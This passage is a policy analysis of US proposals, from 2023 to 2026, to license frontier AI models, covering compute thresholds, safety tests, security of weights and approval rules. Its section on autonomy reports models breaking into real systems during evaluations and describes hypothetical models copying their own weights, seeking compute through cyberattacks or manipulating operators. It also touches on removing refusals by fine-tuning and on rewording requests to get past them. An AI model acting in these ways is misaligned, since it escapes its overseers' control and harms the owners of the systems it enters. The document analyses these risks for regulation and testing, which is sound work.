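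Nvidia's H100 chip can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second at the 16-bit precision often used for training, so 10^20 operations a second would take about 100,000 of these chips. But the chip is about twice as fast at the less precise 8-bit setting, and the bill did not specify which precision to count, so a data center with 60,000 chips could have been above or below the threshold. The largest known AI data center, built by Amazon for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. At its peak it could perform 10^26 operations in less than two days.

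The bill required the Secretary of Commerce to review the definition of a covered model at least every two years in light of what models could do, but the Secretary could only recommend changes to Congress. The threshold would have stayed at 10^26 until Congress passed another law. The framework had allowed a more flexible arrangement. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that a regulation usually can't override a definition in a statute, but that Congress can write a broad definition and let an agency issue and update a more technical one.

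### Models that a compute threshold misses

Suppose someone trains the small model from the table, with 30 billion parameters, mainly on software flaws and ways to exploit them. It might be better at hacking than a much larger general model. Under the 2024 bill it would not have needed a review, because its 9 × 10^23 operations are less than a hundredth of the threshold. The part of the definition about cyber capabilities would not have covered it, because a specialized model also had to meet the compute threshold.

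That part of the definition might not have covered any models for some time. When Epoch AI looked for very large models outside language, images and video, including in biology, it found no publicly disclosed model above even 10^25 operations. Developers had used that much computing on models with broad uses, which the bill covered anyway. A lower threshold for models designed for dangerous fields would have covered more of them, but also more of the tools that security companies use for defense.

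Distillation creates a similar gap. A developer has a large model produce answers and trains a smaller model to imitate them, which can pass on much of the large model's skill at far lower cost. The bill counted the "total quantity of compute power" used to train a model. This probably included only the computing used to train the small model, not the much larger amount used to train the large one. A developer could therefore have released a distilled copy without a review even if the government had prohibited the original.

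Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. A compute threshold can miss models that fine-tuning has made dangerous, and it can also burden people who make minor changes. Someone who downloads Llama 3.1-405B and trains it to stop refusing requests adds very little compute, so the altered model stays well below 10^26 however dangerous it has become. The bill also counted anyone who "fine-tunes" a covered model as a developer. A student who adapted an open-weight model above the threshold to translate poetry and posted the result online would therefore have had to evaluate it and notify the government, as OpenAI would for a new flagship model.

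Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the process strengthens whatever earned a good score, is also training, so the words "total quantity" should include it. The wording is less clear when one company does the original training and another does the reinforcement learning. If the first used 8 × 10^25 operations and the second added 3 × 10^25, the finished model is above the threshold although neither company reached it alone. Reinforcement learning also uses compute to generate the attempts before they are scored, and the bill did not specify whether that compute counted.

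The computing a model does when someone uses it clearly did not count. A model can often solve harder problems if it works on them for longer, as Claude Mythos Preview did in AISI's tests. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the 400-billion-parameter model in the table would need about 8 × 10^19 operations for an attempt of 100 million tokens, AISI's limit. This is roughly two millionths of its training compute. A user could pay for many such attempts and get much more out of the model without changing its legal status.

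Better training methods weaken the link between compute and ability further. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI's Grok 4, which learned from more data in its first stage of training than any earlier model, was not considered markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. A model's test scores would not have affected whether the 2024 bill covered it either. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind the closed models. Whether the bill covered GLM-5.3 would have depended instead on Z.ai's training compute and on whether Americans could use the model.

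A compute threshold is still useful because it is objective and exempts nearly all small developers without anyone having to test their models. It works best as a first filter for deciding which models to examine more closely. If regulators used it as the only test of which models are dangerous, they would miss some of the cases that worried the four senators.

### How many models are above the line

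When the senators introduced their bill in December 2024, it probably covered no publicly known model. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, as the first model in its data with an estimate above 10^26 operations. Epoch's list of the largest models from around mid-2025 contains 33 above 10^25. Only Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, have estimates above 10^26. Epoch considers the Opus figure speculative and thinks the true number was probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, so the model could be on either side of 10^26. The list also includes several leading models, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for which Epoch gives no number.

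The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Developers often don't publish these figures, so outsiders have to infer them from hardware, cost or test scores. Epoch treats its most reliable estimates as accurate to within a factor of three and its least reliable to within a factor of thirty. A licensing office could not enforce a threshold with estimates like these, so it would need developers' own records and the power to check them.

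In May 2025, Epoch projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 operations of training compute by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80. For the start of 2030 it projected 235, with a range of 61 to 528. A licensing office might have to handle many more, because Epoch counts each large training run once and leaves out later versions built from the same model. For example, it counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model, although R1 was the version that drew attention for its reasoning.

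The number of models covered rises quickly because the compute used for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, developers would reach a threshold set at five times the largest existing run in about a year. In April 2024, the 10^26 threshold covered only future models. If it never changed, it would eventually cover models well behind the frontier, while better algorithms would make it possible to build dangerous models below it. Raising the threshold would exempt the models behind the frontier, but it would also exempt more of the dangerous ones.

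### The same number in a 2026 bill

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on July 23, 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill combines the 10^26 threshold with tests of a company's size. It would license independent organizations to assess developers rather than license the models, but its definitions settle several points that the 2024 bill left open.

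The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification, so it would cover the model that two companies trained in turn. It probably would not cover a distilled copy, because the developer of the copy trains a new model instead of modifying the old one. The act also applies only to models trained on broad data and designed for general use, so it would not cover a specialized hacking model, however much computing was used to train it.

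Most of the duties depend on money as well as compute. A "large" developer, together with its affiliates, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. According to a summary from Representative Trahan's office (2026), the figures for a "very large" developer are $5 billion and $10 billion, and it also has every duty of the lower tiers. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and one of the sponsors, said the bill focused on "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

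These tests would exempt the student with the poetry translator from the heavier duties. Because a company has to meet both conditions, they would also exempt a start-up that had spent $3 billion on a model but not yet earned $50 million, even though a model's danger doesn't depend on its developer's sales.

The act handles internal use better than the 2024 bill did. "Deploy" still means making a model available to someone else, unless they are mainly developing or evaluating it. But the act's definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from a developer's own development, storage and use of a model, and large developers would have to publish how they decide whether to use a model internally.

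The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise them by regulation, but could not lower them. The official would have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, even though these are a reason to lower the compute threshold, since they let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. If a company built a model with GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking skills using 5 × 10^25 operations, the official could not bring it under the act without a new law.

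## What a developer would have had to show

Under all four proposals, a developer would have needed evidence that its model was safe enough to release. Under the 2024 bill, the developer would have used this kind of evidence to avoid a ban rather than to win a license. Altman wanted each model to pass specific tests. Blumenthal and Hawley wanted companies to run safety programs, which give more evidence about the company than about any one model.

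The table follows a model from the planning of its training run to its use by customers. CISA is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the civilian agency that helps protect US networks from attack.

| Stage | Altman | Microsoft | Blumenthal–Hawley | Romney framework | 2024 bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Not addressed | Notice of large training runs | Registration, timing unstated | Notice to the government | Not addressed |
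| During training | Not addressed | "Multiple checkpoints" | Risk management, data governance | Safeguards against four risks | Red-teaming to government standards |
| Security of weights | "State-of-the-art" security | Security at licensed data centers | Not addressed | Standards against leaks and theft | Standards from CISA |
| Before release | Risk assessment, set tests | Risk assessment, testing | Testing program | Evaluation for four risks | Government's test, run by the developer |
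| Outside check | Independent audits | Outside testers | Audits by the licensing body | Evaluator not named | Possible government review of results |
| After release | Not addressed | Monitoring | Incident reports | Not addressed | Not addressed |

Only Microsoft's proposal covered every stage, though mostly in short phrases. The 2024 bill described its test in the most detail but required neither notice before training nor reports after release.

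### Before and during training

The Romney framework, as archived by AGORA, would have required developers to notify the government before training a frontier model. Officials could then have prepared their tests during training and checked the developer's security before there were any weights to steal. The senators did not say what the notice should contain or whether training could begin immediately after notification.

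Their U.S. Senate bill dropped this duty, and the reports it required on large data centers did not have to cover what anyone was training there. Developers did have to report on how they were following the bill's red-teaming and security standards. The new office might have learned of a training run that way, but only if those reports were due early, and the bill left deadlines to the Secretary of Commerce.

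Red-teaming is structured testing in which people try to make a model do harm or fail. The bill gave the government a year to write red-teaming standards covering a model's development and training, including the selection of training data. A standard might, for example, have required developers to remove working malware from the training text and to have skilled hackers question the unfinished model.

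Microsoft listed four requirements for a license: advance notice of large training runs, risk assessments that look for dangerous or breakthrough abilities, extensive testing by internal and external experts, and "multiple checkpoints along the way". The white paper does not define a checkpoint. Engineers use the word for a copy of the weights saved partway through training, so Microsoft may have meant tests on unfinished models, which would only give officials information. It may instead have meant points at which the developer would need the regulator's agreement to continue, which would let officials halt a training run that had already cost a great deal of money.

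Early tests would be useful in either case. Microsoft wrote that larger models had shown surprising abilities that nobody could observe at a smaller scale. If a model can break into a test network halfway through training, the developer can tighten security before the model gets better at it.

Microsoft also wanted monitoring after release because, despite rigorous testing, it had sometimes discovered the limits of a model's abilities only through controlled releases to users. Licensees would have had to share important safety developments with the regulator in time for it to act. The terms of release would have depended partly on how well users and officials could handle the remaining risk, so a model might have been acceptable for a bank's security team but not for the general public.

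### Altman's tests and the missing list

Altman came closest to proposing a pass mark. He wanted independent experts to say whether a model had reached the required percentages on its safety tests, according to *Senate Hearing 118-037*, the official transcript of the May 2023 U.S. Senate hearing.

Senator Kennedy then asked in writing for a list of tests that a model has to pass. Altman sent a description of OpenAI's process instead, along with the company's published report on GPT-4's risks. OpenAI sometimes set a numerical target, such as the percentage of outputs in a risk category that the model should refuse to produce. At other times it made a broader judgment about whether its understanding of the risks had "converged" to a reasonably stable point.

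An auditor can check a refusal rate by repeating the test. A company's sense that it has stopped finding new problems is much harder to audit, because a weak testing team will stop finding them sooner than a strong one. If Congress had written OpenAI's 2023 practice into law, a large part of the standard would have depended on the developer's own judgment.

Altman also wrote that licensees could have to assess risks before release and adopt "state-of-the-art" safeguards and security. Tying the standard to the state of the art would have kept it current without new legislation, but it would have stayed low if all the leading companies were careless. The extra work for OpenAI would probably have been modest at first. Altman told the senators that the company had spent more than six months on safety work between the end of GPT-4's training and its release.

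### Four programs without a pass mark

The outline from Senator Blumenthal's office names four programs a developer would have had to maintain: risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and adverse incident reporting. It does not describe any of them, but the terms have fairly settled meanings.

Risk management is a company's routine for working out how its product might cause harm, judging how likely and how serious each harm is, and making someone responsible for reducing it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, had published a voluntary guide to AI risk management in January 2023, and Microsoft had promised to follow it. Data governance means tracking where the training data came from, whether the company may use it and whether it contains anything dangerous. Adverse incident reporting would have required a developer to tell the oversight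 body when something went wrong, much as drug companies report serious side effects.

The senators did not say what pre-deployment tests should look for or which results would be good enough. Read literally, the outline made a license depend on having a testing program, so a company might have qualified even if its model did badly in the company's own tests. This is the kind of box-checking that worried Hartzog at the September 2023 hearing.

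The outline would have shown the public more than any of the other proposals, and it would have given outsiders several ways to catch a careless company. Developers would have had to submit to audits, disclose to users essential information about a model's training data, accuracy, limitations and safety, and give independent researchers the data they needed to evaluate the model. A public database would have listed significant incidents.

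The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that supported the framework, urged in *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023) that the licensing body examine how well a model's safeguards worked, who would have access to its components and how the company kept everyone else out. It also wanted developers to report on the model's ability to write malware, design biological weapons, copy itself and deceive people. Models that clearly posed no catastrophic risk, such as fraud detectors, would have had a quick exemption form. The framework did not include these suggestions, which would have added much of the security and testing content it lacked.

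### The take-home test in the 2024 bill

The sponsors of the 2024 bill called its evaluation a "take-home test", in the Office of Senator Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. The government would set the questions, the developer would answer them on its own premises, and the government could then mark the answers. The process had five steps:

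1. Within a year of the bill becoming law, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Safety designs the test with help from other agencies.
2. The Under Secretary sets a level of baseline risk, meaning what a person could do to create a threat without access to a covered frontier model.
3. Before releasing a model, the developer runs the test and sends in the results with a written notice.
4. If the Under Secretary opens a review, officials assess the results with a standardized rubric, or scoring guide.
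5. They decide whether the developer has done enough to prevent dangerous outputs, and check that it has followed the bill's other rules.

The test had to measure whether a model could produce outputs that raised chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risk above the baseline. It could also examine the model's weights and the types of data used to train it. The Under Secretary could not require developers to test for anything else, so the test did not cover job losses or election manipulation, which had worried senators in 2023.

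The bill mentions baseline risk when describing the test but not when describing the rubric, which covers only whether a model has "sufficient safeguards" against dangerous outputs. An official who followed the rubric literally could therefore fail a model that has no safeguards but adds nothing to baseline risk, such as one that provides no hacking information beyond what any textbook contains. A model that adds a great deal of risk when its safeguards are off might pass if the safeguards work well. The sponsors probably meant officials to look for safeguards only where a model raised the risk, but they did not write that into the bill.

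A take-home test also gives the developer some control over the result. A developer that stopped a hacking test after 10 million tokens might honestly report that the model failed, where AISI, with its limit of 100 million, would have recorded a success. The government could have prevented this by specifying the test conditions in detail. During a review, officials could also have asked for any other materials they considered necessary, perhaps including complete records of the attempts. But the bill did not require an outside tester, and it did not expressly allow officials to run the model themselves.

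The records would also have needed protection. A file showing exactly how a model broke into a network would help an attacker, and Altman had warned in 2023 that a licensing system must keep the information it collects secure. The bill required the office to set up procedures to protect sensitive information.

### Security standards for the weights

The bill would have required CISA to write security standards with the National Security Agency (NSA), NIST and the new Under Secretary. The standards would have covered model weights "and other sensitive information", and developers would have had to follow them and report that they were doing so. The office could have established ways to verify the reports.

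Involving the NSA made sense because the senators worried about theft by foreign intelligence services, among others, and the NSA knows a lot about how those services work. The bill gave officials one year to produce the red-teaming standards and the test, but it set no deadline for the standards for protecting models from theft. A developer could have faced a finished test of its model while CISA was still drafting the rules for protecting it.

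The bill let CISA reuse advice from joint bulletins with other agencies. CISA and its counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and other countries had already written guidance on deploying AI systems securely. Pitt Cyber's *What We're Reading 37* listed that guidance next to the Romney framework. Developers also need advice on security during training, because thieves can take the weights then too.

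The framework's evaluation of a model would have ignored the developer's security. The bill would have partly closed this gap by requiring officials who reviewed a model to check that its developer complied with all the bill's requirements. But the stated ground for banning a model was that it posed insufficiently mitigated risks to national security, so breaking a security rule would not have been enough by itself. Officials could have argued that poor protection of a dangerous model is itself an unmitigated risk, and if that argument failed, they could still have fined the developer.

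For an open-weight model, the standards would have mattered only until release. That period would still have been important, because a thief who copied the weights could have used the model before the government decided whether to allow its release.

### Measuring help with a break-in

If a developer has to show how much its new model would help someone break into a mid-sized company's network, the baseline depends first on who that person is. The bill defined a person as "an individual or entity", which could mean a curious student or a criminal business with forty programmers.

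The senators' 2024 letter suggests using the student as the baseline. In the text from Senator Angus King's office, they conceded that a determined person, especially one with some expertise, could already find much of the dangerous information online. They worried more about a single tool that gathers such knowledge and explains it to non-experts. In one study the letter cites, testers got a language model to explain how to build a dirty bomb. The first answers were widely available information, but further questions produced more precise estimates and recommendations. Under the 2024 bill, the first answers would probably have been at the baseline and the later ones above it.

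For the break-in, the developer might recruit 200 people who can program but have never attacked a network. Each gets 40 hours on a simulated company network, an internet connection and free hacking tools, and half also get the new model. If 3 people in the group without the model succeed and 18 in the group with it do, the model has raised the success rate by 15 percentage points, or sixfold.

If professional hackers' success rate went from 60% to 75%, the increase would again be 15 points, but the rate would be only a quarter higher. The bill did not say whether the absolute or the relative increase counted, or how large it had to be. The choice would matter a great deal to the outcome, since there are far more novices than professionals.

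RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a trial of this kind, run for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants attempted challenges in network operations, operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws, and about half of them had AI tools. A follow-up paper, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), reported that the trial had found no statistically significant benefit from AI. Participants struggled even with AI's help and almost never solved the harder challenges.

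A developer could have submitted that result as evidence that its model did not exceed the baseline, but the evidence would have been weaker than it sounds. With about 78 people in each group, even a rise from two successes to seven, more than triple, would not meet the usual standard for statistical significance.

The result was also soon out of date. Sperisen and colleagues then compared people with AI agents, which carry out the steps of an attack themselves. They concluded that by April 2026 AI had made offensive cyber skills much more widely available, even to people without special expertise, than the language models of 2025 had. Some of the change must come from better models, but the method probably matters too. When a novice has to understand the model's advice and type in each command, the novice's mistakes limit the result. A test for a license would need to let the model carry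 out the attack itself, as a real attacker would.

Measuring what skilled people can do is also hard. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) tested professionals and AI agents on a live organization's network. The professionals had up to ten hours of active work, while most penetration tests last one or two weeks, so a baseline drawn from their results would underestimate a patient human attacker and exaggerate what a model adds. But the organization's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked, which made the network easier for both groups to attack. The sample was too small for firm statistical conclusions.

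The success rate is also only one part of the risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) breaks the risk down into four factors: the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely an attack is to succeed and how much harm a success does. A simple version multiplies them:

expected yearly harm = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

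Suppose 50 criminal groups each attack ten companies a year. If 4% of the attacks succeed and each success costs the victim $2 million, the expected harm is $40 million a year. If a new model raises the success rate to 6% and lets each group attack 20 companies, the expected harm triples to $120 million. A test that measured only the success rate would show a 50% increase and miss the doubling in the number of attacks. A model might also let criminals attack richer and better-defended victims, which would raise the harm per success.

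These models use experts' estimates to connect a test score to the four factors, so the final figure is only as good as those estimates. It would still be more useful to officials than a score alone.

### When other models already give the same help

In the trial with 200 novices, the comparison group had no AI, which was no longer realistic for an attacker by 2026. The next table keeps the new model's result at 18 successes out of 100 and varies what the comparison group may use. All the numbers are invented.

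| What the comparison group may use | Successes out of 100 | Increase from the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Internet and free hacking tools | 3 | 15 |
| The same, plus an open-weight model below 10^26 operations | 12 | 6 |
| The same, plus a rival's model above 10^26 operations | 17 | 1 |

The bill's baseline was what a person could do without a *covered* model. An open-weight model below the compute threshold was not covered, so the baseline included what attackers could do with it, and the new model's increase would be 6. A rival's model above the threshold would normally have been covered, so officials would have had to exclude it from the baseline, even if anyone could download its weights. The exception was a very large foreign model that people in the United States could not use, which was not covered and so counted toward the baseline.

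There is a sensible reason to leave out covered rivals. If they counted, one dangerous release would make every similar model look harmless, and each developer could point to the others. But banning the new model would prevent very few break-ins while the rival stayed on the market. Officials would have had some room to consider this, because the bill allowed them to ban a risky model but did not require it.

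The baseline would also have risen with each new open-weight model below the threshold, so a frontier model that added 15 successes one year might add only 6 the next without being any safer. The bill did not say how often the Under Secretary should recalculate the baseline. If officials updated it every year, a series of small increases could add up to a large one without any single model failing the test. They could avoid this by also publishing the increase over a fixed early baseline, such as an attacker with no AI.

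### Models that act on their own

On May 17, 2024, the last day for comments on the Romney framework, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote to Romney's office. MIRI is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the dangers of AI smarter than people. Its letter, *Re* (2024), called the framework an excellent first step but objected that the senators had dealt only with people misusing models and had left out what MIRI called risks from model autonomy, in which a model does harm that its user never asked for.

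MIRI's mild example was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened some users in 2023 without Microsoft intending it. Its more serious examples were a model launching a cyberattack to get more computing resources, copying its own weights to another computer, or manipulating its operators. None of these requires a malicious user, and all could happen during training or inside the company. MIRI therefore wanted tests for autonomy from training onward, while the framework's evaluation came just before release.

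Security standards would also have had to change. Most aim to keep thieves out, but a model that tries to copy its own weights is already inside the developer's systems. MIRI thought protection against theft would help at first, and that developers should start early on stricter measures because these take time and money to build.

MIRI made other criticisms that also apply to misuse. It said regulators should treat an open-weight model as if it had no refusals, because users can train them out. Its developer could then not rely on refusals to show that the model's safeguards were sufficient. MIRI also estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that took 10^26 operations in April 2024 would take about 6 × 10^24 in December 2026, after four halvings.

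Finally, MIRI wanted outside audits, because AI companies "should not be responsible for grading their own homework". The bill that followed in December partly met this demand by letting government officials assess the developer's work, but the developer still did that work unsupervised.

The senators had reasons for keeping the remit narrow. Their letter presented the framework as an addition to proposals on other risks, and they did not want new rules to keep small companies out of the market. The government also has experts on weapons and computer security, and the bill would have borrowed staff from their agencies, but the government had much less experience with models that misbehave by themselves. MIRI admitted that tests for autonomy are harder than tests for misuse, because the tester has to find out everything a model can do instead of what a person can get it to do, and in 2024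 nobody knew how to be sure of having done that. A licensing office that refused models on the basis of immature tests would have been easy to attack in court and in Congress.

These are good reasons to begin with misuse, but they don't justify forbidding the office to go beyond it. Under the bill, the Under Secretary would have needed a new act of Congress to add a test for manipulation of a model's operators, even after scientists had developed a reliable one.

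The summer 2026 incidents that Martin reported make MIRI's objection look stronger. During security evaluations, models got into real-world systems, mostly by simple means such as exposed passwords. An ordinary person can use an exposed password without AI, so a comparison with baseline risk would have found little or no increase. The models could therefore have passed the bill's test on this point despite breaking into other people's computers.

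Baseline risk measures ability, but these incidents were about what a model does with abilities that many people already have. A better test would give the model ordinary tasks with clear limits and count how often it exceeds them. The model should be compared with a human professional under the same instructions, who would normally stop at the edge of the authorized network. Even a low rate could matter, because a model that oversteps once in 10,000 tasks would do so 500 times a day if it performed five million tasks daily.

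The bill would have given the office some room to respond. Its definition of red-teaming included "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors" related to cyber risks, so the standards for the training stage could have required tests for unauthorized break-ins. The definition would have covered manipulation of staff only if it was connected to one of the five listed risks.

But the office might never have heard about the incidents, because the bill did not require developers to report them, whether they happened before or after release. Blumenthal and Hawley's incident reporting program would have been a better fit if Congress had made clear that it also covered accidents during testing.

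## Prior approval before release

Under a true licensing law, a developer that had submitted its evidence would still have needed officials' approval before releasing the model. The four proposals gave Congress little guidance on how officials should decide whether to approve a release.

### From application to revocation

A developer applies for a license by submitting the information the law requires. Officials then grant or refuse the license under a legal standard. They can attach conditions to the license, such as a limit on who may use the model. They can later suspend or revoke it if the developer breaks a condition or if they discover a danger they missed.

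Altman was clearest about revocation, saying at the May 2023 hearing that he wanted an agency that could take a license away, presumably from a company that broke safety standards. Revocation would be drastic if each license covered a whole company, because one bad model would force the company to withdraw its good ones too. Officials might hesitate to use that power, and most licensing laws give them smaller penalties to try first.

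Blumenthal and Hawley never said outright that the oversight body could refuse a license, although their conditions for one imply that it could. They may have expected the body to accept every registration and later punish companies that broke the rules. The outline from Senator Blumenthal's office would have let the body enforce the rules and private parties sue, and suggested that Congress consider letting state attorneys general enforce the rules too. If Congress had done so, a state could have sued a company over a model even while the company held a valid federal registration for it.

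The Romney framework more clearly required approval before release. In the text archived by AGORA, developers would first "undergo evaluation and obtain a license". The senators did not say when officials could revoke a license or what would happen to a company that released a model without one.

Altman's testimony, the Blumenthal–Hawley outline and the Romney framework set no deadline for a decision and described no way to appeal it. Brad Smith's foreword to the Microsoft white paper summarizes the company's plan and mentions neither a deadline nor an appeal.

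Developers would still have had some protection under the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law that governs how federal agencies make decisions. It requires an agency to decide a license application "within a reasonable time". A court can order the agency to act if it delays unreasonably, and can overturn an arbitrary refusal. Before revoking a license, an agency has to give written notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the violation was willful or public safety requires faster action. The act's definition of a license includes a registration, so Blumenthal and Hawley's use of the word "register" might not have mattered much in court.

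These general rules would have helped AI developers less than they help a pipeline company. A pipeline is still worth building after two years of litigation, but an AI model would be outdated by then, so an appeal would have to be decided within weeks to be useful. Congress would also have to decide how a developer could contest secret evidence, since officials might refuse to approve a model that could be used for hacking because of something an intelligence agency knew. It would also have to decide whether anyone could appeal against an approval, such as a state that thought officials had been too lenient.

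### Microsoft's licenses for models and data centers

Microsoft proposed to regulate AI in three layers: the applications people use, the models underneath them, and the data centers where developers train and run the models. The proposal relied mostly on existing law for applications. For example, a bank that used a model to decide on loans would still have to obey lending law. Developers of highly capable models would need licenses to develop and deploy them, and the data centers that hosted those models would also need licenses.

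A data center's license would depend on its cybersecurity, its physical security and its checks on customers. Microsoft took the idea of customer checks from banking, where "know your customer" rules are meant to catch money laundering and the financing of crime or terrorism. A bank must verify a customer's identity, assess how risky the customer's business is, and watch for suspicious transactions.

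Microsoft expanded this into a duty to know one's cloud, customers and content. Developers of powerful models would have to know the cloud data centers where they developed and deployed them. For sensitive uses, the company that sold the customer access would have to know the customer. That company could be the developer, the maker of an application or the data center operator. The duty to know one's content was about labeling AI-generated video and audio, and has little bearing on hacking.

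Suppose a security company buys access to a model that is good at finding software flaws. The seller verifies the company's identity and records which networks it has permission to test. If the account starts probing a hospital's network in another country, the seller has a reason to suspend it and investigate. This monitoring might catch a criminal who had stolen the company's password, which an identity check alone would not.

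The data-center license would have filled a gap in model licensing, because a decision about release does not protect a model's weights from theft. Inspectors can visit a data center and check its locks, staff and network. The government could also have stopped a model by ordering the data center to shut it down, even if the developer refused to cooperate. Revoking the data center's license would have been a much cruder remedy, since one site may serve hundreds of unrelated businesses.

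Microsoft's plan might have ruled out open-weight releases at the frontier without a separate ban. If a highly capable model could run only in licensed data centers, its developer could hardly publish the weights for people to run anywhere.

The Romney framework had lighter requirements for companies that sold or rented large amounts of computing hardware for AI development. They would have had to report large purchases or heavy use to the government and vet their customers, especially foreign ones, but would not have needed licenses. The four senators aimed these checks at people who might train a dangerous model, while Microsoft also wanted to know who was using one.

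### A hacking model in the Romney framework's tiers

The Romney framework would have used license tiers to control how widely a developer could share a model. A low-risk model could have received a license for open-source release, which would have let anyone download it. For a riskier model, the license might have allowed only "vetted customers or limited public use".

A hypothetical general-purpose model is trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the framework's threshold, so its developer needs a license. The model takes over a small company's simulated network in eight of ten attempts when its safeguards are off, and it refuses 95% of requests for help with a break-in when they are on.

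The evaluator first has to decide whether the safeguards are sufficient. If a model refuses 95% of requests and each attempt is independent, someone who rewords a request 20 times has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. If the developer closes accounts after three refused requests, the chance falls to about 14% until the attacker opens another account. The senators did not say what refusal rate would be good enough, or whether the evaluator should count protections outside the model, such as closing accounts, so two competent evaluators could reach opposite decisions on the same evidence.

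If the model passes, officials presumably could not assign it to the open-source tier, because anyone who downloaded the weights could remove its refusals. Officials would have to choose between vetted customers and limited public use, and the framework defined neither. It did not specify whether the government or the developer would vet customers, or how a volunteer programmer with no employer to vouch for them could qualify.

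"Limited public use" could mean a cap on the number of users, a cap on how much each user can do, or a public version that refuses hacking requests. A cap of a million users would keep out few criminals, because they can sign up as early as anyone else. A cap on each user's activity would interfere with long attacks, but also with long security audits. A public version that refuses hacking requests would let most people use the model for ordinary work, but it would depend on the same refusals that the evaluator had just found hard to judge.

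Two licenses would probably work best for this model, one for a public version with strong refusals and another for a less restricted version for vetted defenders. The senators did not say whether a model could be in two tiers at once. They also did not describe a tier for models too dangerous for any release. Officials would presumably have refused to license those models.

A model's risk can also change after officials license it. The risk falls if software makers patch the flaws the model can exploit, and rises if someone finds a better way to direct the model's attacks. Officials could move a hosted model to a stricter tier by ordering the developer to cut off some customers, but they could not do this with an open-weight model because people would already have copies. Mistakenly approving a model for the open-source tier would therefore be permanent. That is a good reason to demand stronger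 evidence for that tier than for the others, but the framework did not require it.

Updates to a licensed model raise a similar problem. Requiring a new license for every small update would make the agency spend much of its time on trivial changes, but requiring none would let a developer get a license for a model with weak hacking skills and then train it to hack well. A sensible rule would require a new evaluation when an update noticeably improved the model's results on dangerous tasks, though the developer would have to rerun the tests to find out whether it had.

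### The MONITOR Act of 2026

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, brought licensing back to the Senate on December 3, 2026, when he introduced the MONITOR Act as part of a larger AI safety package (press release, Targeted News Service). Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the act would create a full licensing regime, requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law.

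In September, Schiff (2026) praised a different idea in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, which was to put "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies to evaluate and report risks. Schiff wanted a law requiring them at every company. Monitors can warn the public about a model, but a licensing regime would also require the developer to get the government's consent before releasing it.

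The MONITOR Act resembles the Romney framework in its central rule and differs in much of the rest:

| Point | Romney framework, 2024 | MONITOR Act, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Outline for discussion | Senate bill |
| Rule on release | License needed first | Approval needed first |
| Models | Above 10^26 operations, and either general-purpose or for one of four sensitive fields | Advanced AI models |
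| Testing | Evaluator not named | Independent verification organizations |
| Decision | One of four possible government bodies | New regulator in the Commerce Department |
| Stronger state laws | Not addressed | Remain in force |

Hashim and colleagues do not report what standard a model would have to meet, how long the regulator could take, whether a developer could appeal or what the penalties would be. They also don't mention tiers. These details would largely determine how strict the act was in practice. A regulator that had to approve any model with "reasonable" safeguards within 30 days would be much weaker than one that could wait for proof of safety.

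Under the act, independent organizations would test the models and the regulator would decide whether to approve their release. The regulator could therefore manage with a smaller technical staff, but it would still need people who could recognize a bad test. If developers could choose and pay their testers, as companies do with financial auditors, a tester might worry about losing business if it was strict. The regulator could reduce this problem by assigning testers itself.

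Federal approval would not always be enough, because a company with a MONITOR license would still have to follow any state rules that were stronger than the federal ones. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a growing consensus in state bills, including California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act, that developers should implement and publish safety frameworks. If a state created a stricter license, a company might need two approvals for the same model.

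Approval before release also comes too late if a model causes harm while only the developer's staff are using it. On September 16, 2026, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund urged senators to require more examination of models before both internal and external deployment, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The coalition cited incidents in which models had escaped human oversight. It asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits, but did not ask for licenses. A rival proposal in the House, the SAFE AI Act, would require tests before internal use, according to Hashim and colleagues.

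### The cost of waiting

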